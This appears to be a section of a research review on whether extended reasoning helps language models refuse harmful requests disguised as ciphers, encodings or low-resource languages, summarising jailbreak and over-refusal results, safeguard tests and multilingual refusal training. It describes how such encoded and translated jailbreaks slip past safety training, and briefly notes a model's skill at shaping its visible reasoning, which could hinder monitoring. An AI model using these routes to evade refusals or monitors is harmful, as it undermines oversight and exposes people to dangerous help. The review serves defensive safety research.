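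The outcome also seems to depend mainly on how the reasoning begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that in distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused. Ri and colleagues found that once they fixed the first 20% of a chain of thought, different continuations rarely changed the outcome. So adding more thinking at the end should have little effect on plain requests.

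With a difficult cipher, though, the first 20% of the chain of thought might contain only a few decoded letters. A useful experiment would cut it just before the full decoded request appears, and again just after, and compare how often the model refuses. That would help separate the effect of restating the request from the effect of thinking longer.

Fu and colleagues tested models in a setting closer to decoding, where a model has to work out a request's harmful aim before it can judge the request. More reasoning effort led to more refusals but did not eliminate unsafe answers. More reasoning made little difference on plain requests, so this result suggests that thinking helps most when the model has to work out what a request is for.

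### The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, tried to explain why extra thinking helps against some attacks but not others. They started from a result in OpenAI's experiments where extra thinking helped only a little. Attackers slightly altered images to mislead a version of o1 that could read pictures. The model misclassified about 46% of the images, and still misclassified 39% with the most thinking.

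The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis states that extra computation while answering protects a model more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A rule can help only if the model understands the input well enough to apply the rule to it. In one example, a model without special training described an altered picture of a water bird as an abstract image of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only this description, classified the picture as "seashore" whether it thought briefly or at length.

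The idea depends on compositional generalization, the ability to understand a new combination through its familiar parts. A model that has never seen a particular attacked input can still reason about it if it can represent the parts properly.

McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that reads images. One had no training on altered images, one had a little and one had a lot. An attacker changed an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers repeated the model's instruction as a crude substitute for more thinking.

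Five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained version, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. When the attacker could make only smaller changes, which kept the images closer to the training data, the lightly trained version gained more, going from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. Both results fit the hypothesis.

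A test with written reasoning is less convincing. On 200 altered images, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the untrained version, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. The researchers count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is small for 200 images. They also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. It gained little from longer thinking until they trained its image-reading component on altered images.

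### Predictions for ciphers and rare languages

All of these experiments used images, so any prediction about encoded text is an inference from the hypothesis. The prediction also depends on what counts as "training data". Base64 is common in pretraining but probably rare in safety training. If an input has to resemble the safety examples, extra thinking will do little for base64 unless developers add it to those examples. But McDonald and colleagues' argument is about whether a model can follow instructions on an input, and pretraining can provide that ability. The predictions below assume that it does.

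Extra thinking should help when the encoding is familiar, such as base64 for a model that decodes it well. The model can turn the request into ordinary English and apply its safety rules to it. Harmful answers should become less common with more thinking, without rising much at first, because the model could already decode most of the requests.

The effect of longer thinking is harder to predict for an invented cipher. Take one that moves the first letter of each word forward by one place, the second by two and so on, so that "cat" becomes "dcw". The encoded text would be unlike anything in the training data, but the alphabet, counting and English words are all familiar. A model would misread most requests if it thought only briefly. With more thinking, it would decode them and might fulfil some of the harmful ones. With more still, it could judge the decoded text as it would any English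 request. Harmful answers would therefore rise and then fall as thinking time increased, though a model with too little time might never reach the point where they start to fall.

Thinking may help more with ciphers than the experiments on altered images suggest. A cipher preserves every letter, so a model can still recover the request by explicitly decoding it, whereas a model that misperceives an image may have lost the information it needs.

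This advantage largely disappears for a rare language such as Twi. A model can't work out the meaning of an unknown Twi word by applying a rule, however long it thinks, although it may sometimes guess from context. The hypothesis therefore predicts that longer thinking will help least with rare languages, and suggests that it would help more after training on more Twi text. In models that already read Swahili well, Swahili should behave more like a familiar encoding.

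If extra thinking improved refusal as much in Twi, which models understand poorly, as in base64, which they understand well, that would count against the hypothesis. A proper test would compare the two in the same model at several levels of thinking, and would also check whether the model can read the requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

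## Tests of finished models on encoded requests

A finished model is one that its developer has trained and released. Tests of these models show how they respond to encoded requests, but the models differ in so many ways that it is hard to credit a good result to reasoning. The results are also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the encoded text each model could decode.

### How well recent models read disguised text

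Poor decoding used to give some protection against harmful answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, measured how much of this protection remains. They gave five Claude models multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, both in plain form and under 28 disguises, 19 of which used ciphers. For each disguise, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score. They then calculated how much of its accuracy each model had lost:

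relative loss = (plain accuracy − disguised accuracy) / plain accuracy

Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

These figures measure how much ability each model retains when requests are disguised, not how often it would help with a harmful one. They matter because misreading no longer offers much protection. If a model understands nearly every disguised request, its safety depends almost entirely on whether it refuses the harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on disguises reducing a model's ability when they write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

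Better decoding seems to explain much of the difference between models. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that decoding success correlated strongly with task precision (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

The losses may understate how often the weaker models misread the text, because a model can guess the right answer to a question it can't read. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions in plain text. If it couldn't read a cipher at all, it would still score about 25% by guessing, so it could lose at most about 35 points. A loss of 20 points, close to Haiku's average, would then mean it failed to read about 57% of the questions (20 / 35). This assumes that misreading causes the whole loss, which is probably too simple.

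Disguises also reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology benchmark that mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complex disguise uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, though they didn't test this. If they are right, decoding might also make a model worse at judging borderline requests, which can take several steps of reasoning.

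The gap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't show how much thinking helped, because Opus 4.6 is a more capable model and was the only one to run at maximum effort. The researchers also tested Opus 4.6 without maximum effort, which gives a better clue. The extra thinking substantially increased the share of disguises under which the model's accuracy barely fell. Thinking therefore probably helps models read disguised text, but better reading could lead to more refusals, more harmful answers or both.

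Bin Safi tested ten open models on harmful requests in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). The largest, Gemma 3 27B, refused 74% of the requests, more than any other model, but it also gave the most on-topic answers (14%) and the most answers with specific harmful content (4%). Models that engaged more with harmless Arabizi requests also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones (r = 0.96). Ten models from three families are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that many of the weaker models' failures to refuse came from poor understanding of Arabizi.

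Many open models still can't read common encodings, which limits what outsiders can learn from them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped a ROT13 test because none of its models could decode ROT13, and left Llama 3.1 8B out of a base64 test because it couldn't decode base64. In the two remaining models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, about a fifth of responses to harmful base64 requests scored above 0.3 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 harmfulness scale. A low rate of harmful answers from models like these is a poor guide to how Opus 4.6 would behave.

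### Decoding harmful text without acting on it

A model given harmful text in a cipher can fail by complying with a harmful instruction or by writing harmful text itself. In June 2025, Maskey and colleagues tested these failures separately by asking five models to decode different kinds of text. None was a reasoning model, although the prompts asked for step-by-step work and included a solved example for each cipher.

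For each of nine ciphers and encryption methods, the researchers prepared 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 openings of harmful answers. If a model decoded harmless text well but harmful instructions badly, they took this as a sign that it was refusing the instructions. They took poor decoding of the harmful answers as a sign that it was avoiding harmful output.

The safety comparison used only the four easiest of the nine methods because the models could barely read the other five. One of those five was Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five symbols. None of the models could read it, perhaps because it is rare in pretraining text and breaks a message into almost eight times as many tokens. This failure lowers every average in the table, which gives the share of texts that each model decoded exactly.

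| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Openings of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Claude decoded both kinds of harmful text much less often than harmless text. GPT-4o decoded harmful and harmless text about equally often. Mistral Large and Gemini couldn't read the harmless texts either, so their results provide almost no evidence about safety.

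GPT-4o mini's lower scores on harmful instructions probably reflect small changes to the text more than outright refusals. In the Caesar cipher, its exact matches fell from 58% on harmless texts to 30% on harmful instructions, but the character-level similarity between its output and the original was almost the same (0.93 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of these changes may be deliberate. Maskey and colleagues describe models writing "boom" in place of "bomb", which prevents an exact match but isn't really a refusal.

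GPT-4o's willingness to decode harmful answers is also less worrying than it sounds, because the texts were only short openings that promised help, which are much less dangerous than actual instructions. The test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have decoded a full set of dangerous instructions, let alone written one in reply to an encoded request.

### Checking the text before and after decoding

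Maskey and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with added safeguards, which bears more directly on explicit decoding. They applied Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to the encoded input in one test and to GPT-4o's decoded output in another. They also had GPT-4o check its own output, and tried a filter that blocks text with unusually improbable wording. The table again shows the share of texts decoded exactly, averaged over the four easiest ciphers.

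| Safeguard on GPT-4o | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Openings of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Filter for improbable text | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Llama Guard on the encoded input | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama Guard on the decoded output | 49% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o checks its own output | 48% | 6% | 2% |

Llama Guard made almost no difference when applied to the encoded input, but when applied to the decoded output, it blocked most of the harmful text and let the harmless text through. This is good evidence that a safety check works far better after encoded text has been decoded into plain English. The filter for improbable text blocked harmless and harmful messages about equally, because it reacted to how the text looked.

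However, the decoding task made the checks easier than they would be in normal use. GPT-4o's output was the decoded text, so Llama Guard could classify it directly. When a reasoning model answers an encoded request, the decoded version may appear only in its chain of thought, and the same model has to decode the request and assess whether it is harmful. Because Maskey and colleagues count a refusal to decode as over-refusal, the checks that worked best against harmful text also produced far too many refusals by their standard.

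### Refusing harmless encoded requests

Many tests of encoded requests leave out harmless ones. In their study of look-alike letters, Zhang and colleagues note that two widely used tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, don't mention encodings or ciphers. A good XSTest score therefore can't show that a model would answer a harmless question written in an unusual alphabet.

In one set of tests, Mistral 7B refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% when the requests used look-alike letters. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to more than 60%, so the higher refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't show that the encoding made the model much safer.

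To find out why, Zhang and colleagues ran a test that kept the usual instructions, which announce an encoding and ask the model to work with it, but left the request in ordinary letters. The next table gives refusal rates for harmless requests only. Its last column comes from a separate run with another special alphabet, whose letters look like bold type.

| Model | Plain text | Plain text with encoding instructions | Look-alike letters | Bold-style letters |
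|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | 9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | 100% |

Telling Llama that a request was encoded, without changing its letters, raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 10% to 83%. The announcement had little effect on Qwen, which refused more often once the letters were changed. Comparing only plain text with the fully encoded version would have made the changed letters seem responsible in both models.

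The results also depend on the encoding. With look-alike letters, Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, but with bold-style letters it refused harmful requests 18 percentage points more often than harmless ones. A test on one encoding is therefore weak evidence about how the same model handles others. Mistral couldn't read the bold-style letters and refused everything written in them. Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings, and only look-alike and bold-style letters passed their checks for readability and reliable scoring on more than one model.

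None of these four is a reasoning model. A model that decoded the request before deciding might pay less attention to the announcement and more to the question, and should then refuse fewer harmless requests. But in OpenAI's ROT13 example, o1's reasoning counted the disguise against the user, so a reasoning model could also become more suspicious.

### Comparing models with and without reasoning

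The clearest test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and check whether it misreads encoded requests or refuses harmless ones. The closest existing comparisons each leave out part of this.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ordinary chat models with versions distilled into reasoning models. It measures how often each model refuses harmful requests and how helpful it is with harmless ones, so a model can't score well just by refusing everything. But distillation changes a model's parameters as well as teaching it to reason. If a distilled model refuses less often than the original, the cause may be a lack of safety examples in its training data rather than reasoning, as Yong and Bach's repair with 50 such examples suggests.

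A model that can answer with or without extended thinking avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports results in both modes for harmful requests made in a single message. Overall, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.76% of the time, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports slight improvements in both modes, so the newer model's gain can't have come only from thinking longer. These scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for thinking to help. Encoded requests might leave more room, and comparing the same two modes would be a good way to test this.

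Fu and colleagues studied harmful aims that a model has to infer, though they didn't use encodings. When the request appeared in full, models responded safely 100% of the time in short inputs and 95% in the longest. When models had to combine incomplete pieces of information to see the aim, the rate in short inputs fell to 52–60%, depending on the kind of inference. The gap also appeared in models without reasoning.

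This is a reason to doubt that reasoning will fully restore refusal when a request is hard to recover. But a decoded message is easier to judge than an aim pieced together from hints, because the whole request is in one sentence. A model that writes out that sentence correctly should perform closer to the 95–100% that Fu and colleagues found for explicit requests.

In September 2026, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reported that frontier models still failed on some encoded requests with reasoning off. It also noted, without giving figures, that with reasoning on the models restated requests in English and their safety training remained effective.

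### What Anthropic's system cards report

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, and they publish some of the results in system cards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it handled harmful single-message requests somewhat less well than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, had high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

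The table of contents in the Fable and Mythos card lists no separate section on encoded requests. Anthropic may include some in its general tests, but an overall score would barely reflect how the model handles them. If 2% of the harmful requests in a test were encoded, a model that fulfilled all of those and refused the rest would still score 98%.

Testing a released product can also be misleading. According to the card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable adds safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. If Fable doesn't answer an encoded question in one of these areas, an outside tester may not know whether the model recognized the harm or a separate classifier stopped the exchange. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so testing the same model without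 them could produce worse results, even with the same amount of reasoning.

### Why small differences are hard to trust

Misreadings are harder to detect when a company doesn't show the model's chain of thought. An outside tester sees only the answer and has to guess, even after running a separate decoding test, whether the model decoded the request correctly before refusing it.

A visible chain of thought can leave out things the model understood. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what they write in their extended thinking. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

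Models also change between tests, so if a study names only the product, a later tester may use a different model without knowing it. Maskey and colleagues gave the dates of the versions they used, all from mid-2024, so it is clear which models their results apply to. Comparing an older chat model with a newer reasoning model, like comparing GPT-4o with o1, does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways too.

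Results can vary between runs of the same test. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a test on the same open models, the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests changed by 1 to 6 percentage points. Reasoning models may vary more, since *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that the opening sentence alone could determine whether a model refused some prompts. One answer to each request is therefore a weak basis for ranking models with similar scores.

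Automated judges can overcount both jailbreaks and refusals. Zhang and colleagues used one judge to detect successful jailbreaks, but it flagged 61% to 70% of responses to harmless plain-text requests because, in practice, it detected any response that wasn't a refusal. Their refusal judge counted responses that merely repeated the encoded text as refusals. The researchers found twelve faults in their own testing, six of which made models look safer than they were. They suspect that such faults often go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to look for a bug when no attack appears to have worked.

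Unusual text also makes responses harder to judge. Bin Safi had two judge models decide whether each response engaged with the request, either by answering or by refusing it. The judges agreed on 99.1% of responses to requests in ordinary English, but on 80.2% when digits replaced some of the letters. For Arabic, agreement fell from 95.0% in the usual script to 76.7% in Arabizi.

Judging whether answers are harmful is another source of error. Of the 548 on-topic answers to harmful requests in Bin Safi's main test, only 116 contained specific, usable harmful content. Counting all 548 as harmful would have overstated the number of harmful answers almost fivefold. With that method, a reasoning model that decoded more requests and answered them with safety warnings could look more dangerous than a model that misread every request.

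## Low-resource languages: tests and training experiments

Translating Swahili into English, unlike decoding a cipher, doesn't follow a fixed rule. A model may know only some of the words, so it can understand the general subject of a request but miss the detail that makes it harmful. Human translators make the same kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a widely used set of test translations, a question about hot-wiring a car had been translated into Bengali as a question about warming one up.

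A cipher can be a sign of bad intent but a rare language isn't, so the model has to judge a request in a rare language on its content alone. A reasoning model may translate the request into English in its chain of thought, much as it would decode a cipher, or it may reason in the user's language.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating the question sometimes introduces errors they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language.

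### MultiJail and the early finding

The standard test in this area comes from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used in pretraining. High-resource languages each made up more than 1% of it, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones.

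They then added 300 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had native speakers translate all 315 into nine languages, making a dataset of 3,150 prompts called MultiJail. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the English prompts, 3.6% of those in the three high-resource languages and 10.2% of those in the three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. These are harmful compliance rates, because the total includes responses that made no sense.

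Deng and colleagues call this the "unintentional" scenario, in which people simply ask in their own language. When the researchers added English instructions designed to defeat safeguards, unsafe answers became much more common and the differences between groups of languages mostly disappeared.

The prompts GPT-4 failed on varied by language. For 27.3% of the prompts, it gave an unsafe answer in at least one language, but its average rate of unsafe answers in a single non-English language was only 6.0%. If GPT-4 had translated every request accurately and judged them the same way, it should have failed on mostly the same prompts in every language.

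A difference of one or two percentage points on MultiJail deserves little weight, because the benchmark has flaws. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues rated 945 of the translations, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found noticeable problems in about 11%. A judge model also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model might lose points for answering such a question helpfully.

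### Grok with and without reasoning

Later studies mostly agree with the 2023 result. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a consistent body of work finding that models are more vulnerable in languages with fewer resources. One of the clearest exceptions appears in work that also compares reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Zhang and colleagues tested models from five companies on MultiJail, collecting ten answers to each prompt at each setting. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, while xAI's Grok models and the DeepSeek models did worst in English. The companies also differed widely. Depending on the model and settings, Claude gave unsafe answers 2.3% to 4.4% of the time, and Grok 5.3% to 28.1%. All of these models are smaller or older than the companies' current flagships.

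The test included two Grok models, each in a version with reasoning and a version without.

| Grok versions | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| With reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

If the paired versions differ only in reasoning, reasoning removed 72% of the unsafe answers in English and 64% in Bengali. This is good evidence that the benefit isn't confined to English. But because Grok was already safer in Bengali than in English, the result isn't evidence that reasoning closes the usual gap, where models are less safe in low-resource languages.

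Obvious failures to understand the language had little effect on Grok's measured safety in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers that showed such failures. It flagged about 4% of Grok's answers in Javanese, 2% in Swahili and less than 1% in Bengali, and correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. Grok could still have looked safer in Bengali because it understood less, since the check catches only obvious failures, such as asking for a translation or replying off topic. It would miss a refusal based on recognizing one alarming word.

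Refusals were also less stable in low-resource languages, where more prompts produced a mix of safe and unsafe answers when the researchers repeated them. A test that takes only one answer per prompt is therefore less reliable in these languages.

### Low rates from models that can't read

Smaller models often seem safe in low-resource languages because they don't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gave models an optional tool and examined their replies to harmful requests when they didn't use it. Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 65.5% of these replies in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole were refusals. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, refused in about a fifth of its replies. In more than 70%, it misunderstood the request or said it couldn't read the language.

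By contrast, more than 96% of replies from the two models with 27 to 31 billion parameters were refusals, and none cited the language as the reason. But one of them, Gemma 4 31B, also answered harmful requests directly between 1.7% and 24.5% of the time, depending on the language, most often in Igbo.

The effect of language also depends on the kind of request. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B refused disguised requests from WildJailbreak more often in Bengali than in English, by 28 and 41 percentage points. Answers that weren't refusals were also less harmful outside English. The researchers think this is because the models were worse at following long role-play instructions in other languages, not because they were safer. For direct requests, answers more often became more harmful outside English.

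According to the same study, a limit of 768 tokens cut off more answers in other languages than in English, because text in many scripts takes more tokens. This made the cut-off answers look less harmful.

### Which language the model thinks in

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, found that open reasoning models write their reasoning mostly in English or Chinese, whatever language the user writes in. They consistently reasoned in English when the request was in Swahili or Telugu. The models still wrote their final answers in the user's language.

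The researchers then controlled which language the models reasoned in by supplying the first word or phrase of the reasoning. They tested four models on machine-translated versions of 500 mathematics problems and 2,000 prompts that had triggered OpenAI's content filter. The table gives averages over the four models.

| User's language | Maths correct, thinking in English | Maths correct, thinking in user's language | Harmful answers, thinking in English | Harmful answers, thinking in user's language |
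|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

Thinking in English more than doubled accuracy on mathematics in Swahili but barely changed the rate of harmful answers. Only Russian showed a safety difference of more than one percentage point. Tam and colleagues suggest that thinking in languages other than English and Chinese reduces harmful answers. It did so for several languages in some models, but the averages don't support this as a general rule.

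These results don't show whether English reasoning helps a model judge a request in Swahili. The models solved far fewer problems in Swahili than in Chinese even when they reasoned in English, so they probably misread some of the harmful prompts too. The test didn't check whether the models understood the prompts, so the effects of better understanding and more frequent refusal could have cancelled out.

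A safety classifier avoids part of the problem because it only has to label a request, not answer it. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) compared versions of a 3-billion-parameter classifier. The version not trained to reason scored 96.9 out of 100 in English but 69.3 in Bengali. Two versions trained to reason scored 86.4 and 89.5 in Bengali, with little change in their English scores. So reasoning can help a model recognize harm in a language it handles less well, though the test had only 100 cases, all of them harmful.

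### Swapping in the English reasoning

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested whether a model's answer follows from its recognition of harm. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, which often think in English even when the prompt is in another language. For each MultiJail prompt in a language such as Nepali, they replaced the model's chain of thought with the one it had written for the English version. The model then wrote its answer to the non-English prompt.

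This swap barely changed how safe the models were, which suggests that poor translation in the reasoning was not the main cause of unsafe answers. The table shows the share of prompts with unsafe answers.

| Prompt language | Qwen3-8B, own reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning from English prompt | Gemma 4 12B, own reasoning | Gemma 4 12B, reasoning from English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8% | – | 4.8% | – |
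| Chinese | 9.2% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Korean | 14.9% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Thai | 13.3% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Afrikaans | 15.6% | 14.9% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Bengali | 15.9% | 16.2% | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| Nepali | 27.6% | 27.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The models' own reasoning about a Bengali prompt was apparently about as useful for safety as their reasoning about the English one, so the translation step seems to have worked. But reasoning that usually led to a safe answer in English seems to have done so less reliably in Nepali. With reasoning generated from the English prompts, Qwen gave unsafe answers to 27.9% of the Nepali prompts, compared with 11.8% of the English ones. If the English figure came from the same chains of thought, then for at least 16% of the prompts the same reasoning led to a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Nepali.

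Nepali is an extreme case. For the other five languages, Qwen's results with the swapped reasoning were within five percentage points of its English result, and MultiJail's flaws make those gaps hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often an unsafe answer followed a safe chain of thought. For Qwen on MultiJail, the rate was about 0.3% of prompts in English, 5.7% in Bengali and 6.7% in Nepali. On a second set of harmful prompts, it was 0% in English and 14.0% in Nepali. Qwen answered 27.6% of the Nepali MultiJail prompts unsafely, so about a quarter of those unsafe answers followed safe reasoning. The rest followed reasoning that the judge had also rated unsafe.

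### The language of the answer

One possible explanation is that most of models' refusal training is in English. A model might recognize that a request in Javanese is harmful and still be less likely to refuse in Javanese than in English.

*English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separated the language of the request from the language of the answer. It tested two chat models without reasoning, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on MultiJail. The table below shows the share of unsafe answers for the three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

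| Request | Answer | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource language | Low-resource language | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| English | Low-resource language | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Low-resource language | English | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Translating the request into English helped Llama a little and DeepSeek hardly at all, while having the models answer in English removed most unsafe answers. If the main difficulty were understanding the request, we would expect the opposite. The figures cover only prompts for which a model used the requested language in all three settings, so they may not be typical of other prompts.

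A second test used all of MultiJail and instructed the models to think and answer in English. Unsafe answers in the low-resource languages fell from 25.1% to 5.4% for Llama and from 29.7% to 12.4% for DeepSeek. Because the test changed the language of both the thinking and the answer, it doesn't show how much thinking in English contributed. Answers in English are also of little use to someone who can't read the language.

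Zhang and colleagues' method, E-Proxy, instead uses English as a bridge in training. They took 50 harmful English requests, added an instruction to answer in a particular language, and paired each with a standard refusal in that language. Doing this for ten languages produced 500 examples. The models learned to write refusals in Swahili, for example, from training that included no harmful requests in Swahili.

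Unsafe answers in the low-resource languages then fell to 0.1% for Llama and 1.0% for DeepSeek. Training on fully translated requests and refusals lowered them to 2.0% and 4.0%, but damaged Llama's general ability much more. On multiple-choice questions in five languages, Llama's accuracy was 47.0% before training, 44.2% after E-Proxy and 25.2% after training on translations, which is about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

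E-Proxy is the strongest evidence here that a model can apply what it knows about refusing in English to requests in other languages. However, the training data contained only refusals, and multiple-choice questions are a weak test of over-refusal.

### Training in some languages and testing in others

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, reports an experiment close to the withheld-data experiment that would test OpenAI's claim, but with languages instead of ciphers and models that don't reason. The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove their ability to refuse. They trained these models to prefer refusals over harmful answers, using 2,889 pairs of answers per language. They tried four mixtures of languages and tested every model on 1,400 harmful prompts in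 each of 12 European languages.

The study puts English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese in its high-resource group, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian in its low-resource group. The table gives average rates of harmful answers.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
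| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original chat model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

After training in English alone, the larger model's rate of harmful answers averaged 9.1% in the low-resource languages and reached 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages brought the average below 1%. The researchers fairly conclude that English isn't enough, although English-only training achieved about 88% of the improvement that the full data achieved in the low-resource languages.

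The results for the smaller 8B model don't fit this conclusion well. The researchers describe the balanced mixture as best for both sizes, but for the 8B model it gave the highest average rate of harmful answers of the four mixtures in the low-resource languages. They also trained separate 8B models on one language each, with equal amounts of data. The English-trained model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the Latvian prompts, while the Latvian-trained model gave them to 8.1% of the Latvian prompts and 35% of the English ones.

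The 8B model's success may have had a downside. After English-only training, it answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it was refusing in English, that would fit the finding that models refuse more readily in English than in other languages.

OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b behaved similarly. It gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of the prompts in any of the 12 languages, the best result among the released models in the study, and nearly always refused with the same English sentence. This gives some support to the view that reasoning models can refuse across languages, but it doesn't show that reasoning was the cause, because the study didn't compare the model with a version that doesn't reason.

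The experiment may overstate how well training generalizes from English. The original Llama models had learned to refuse in many languages before other developers removed that behavior, so English training might have revived old refusals instead of extending new ones to other languages. The low-resource languages in the experiment also have far more text online than Twi or Amharic, and much less might carry over to those two.

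### Translating the reasoning

In a project published by BlueDot, Zahraa Al Sahili trained a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model that reasons in the user's language. The model was trained separately on three versions of the STAR-1 safety examples: the original English, one with only the prompts translated, and one with both the prompts and the reasoning translated. The test languages were English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

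| Training | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English examples | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement Al Sahili reports came from translating the prompts. On StrongREJECT, this raised the share of safe answers by 14.5 percentage points, and translating the reasoning as well added 2.1 more. Al Sahili concludes that translating the reasoning matters, but a difference that small is weak evidence because the study used one model, an automatic judge and machine translations.

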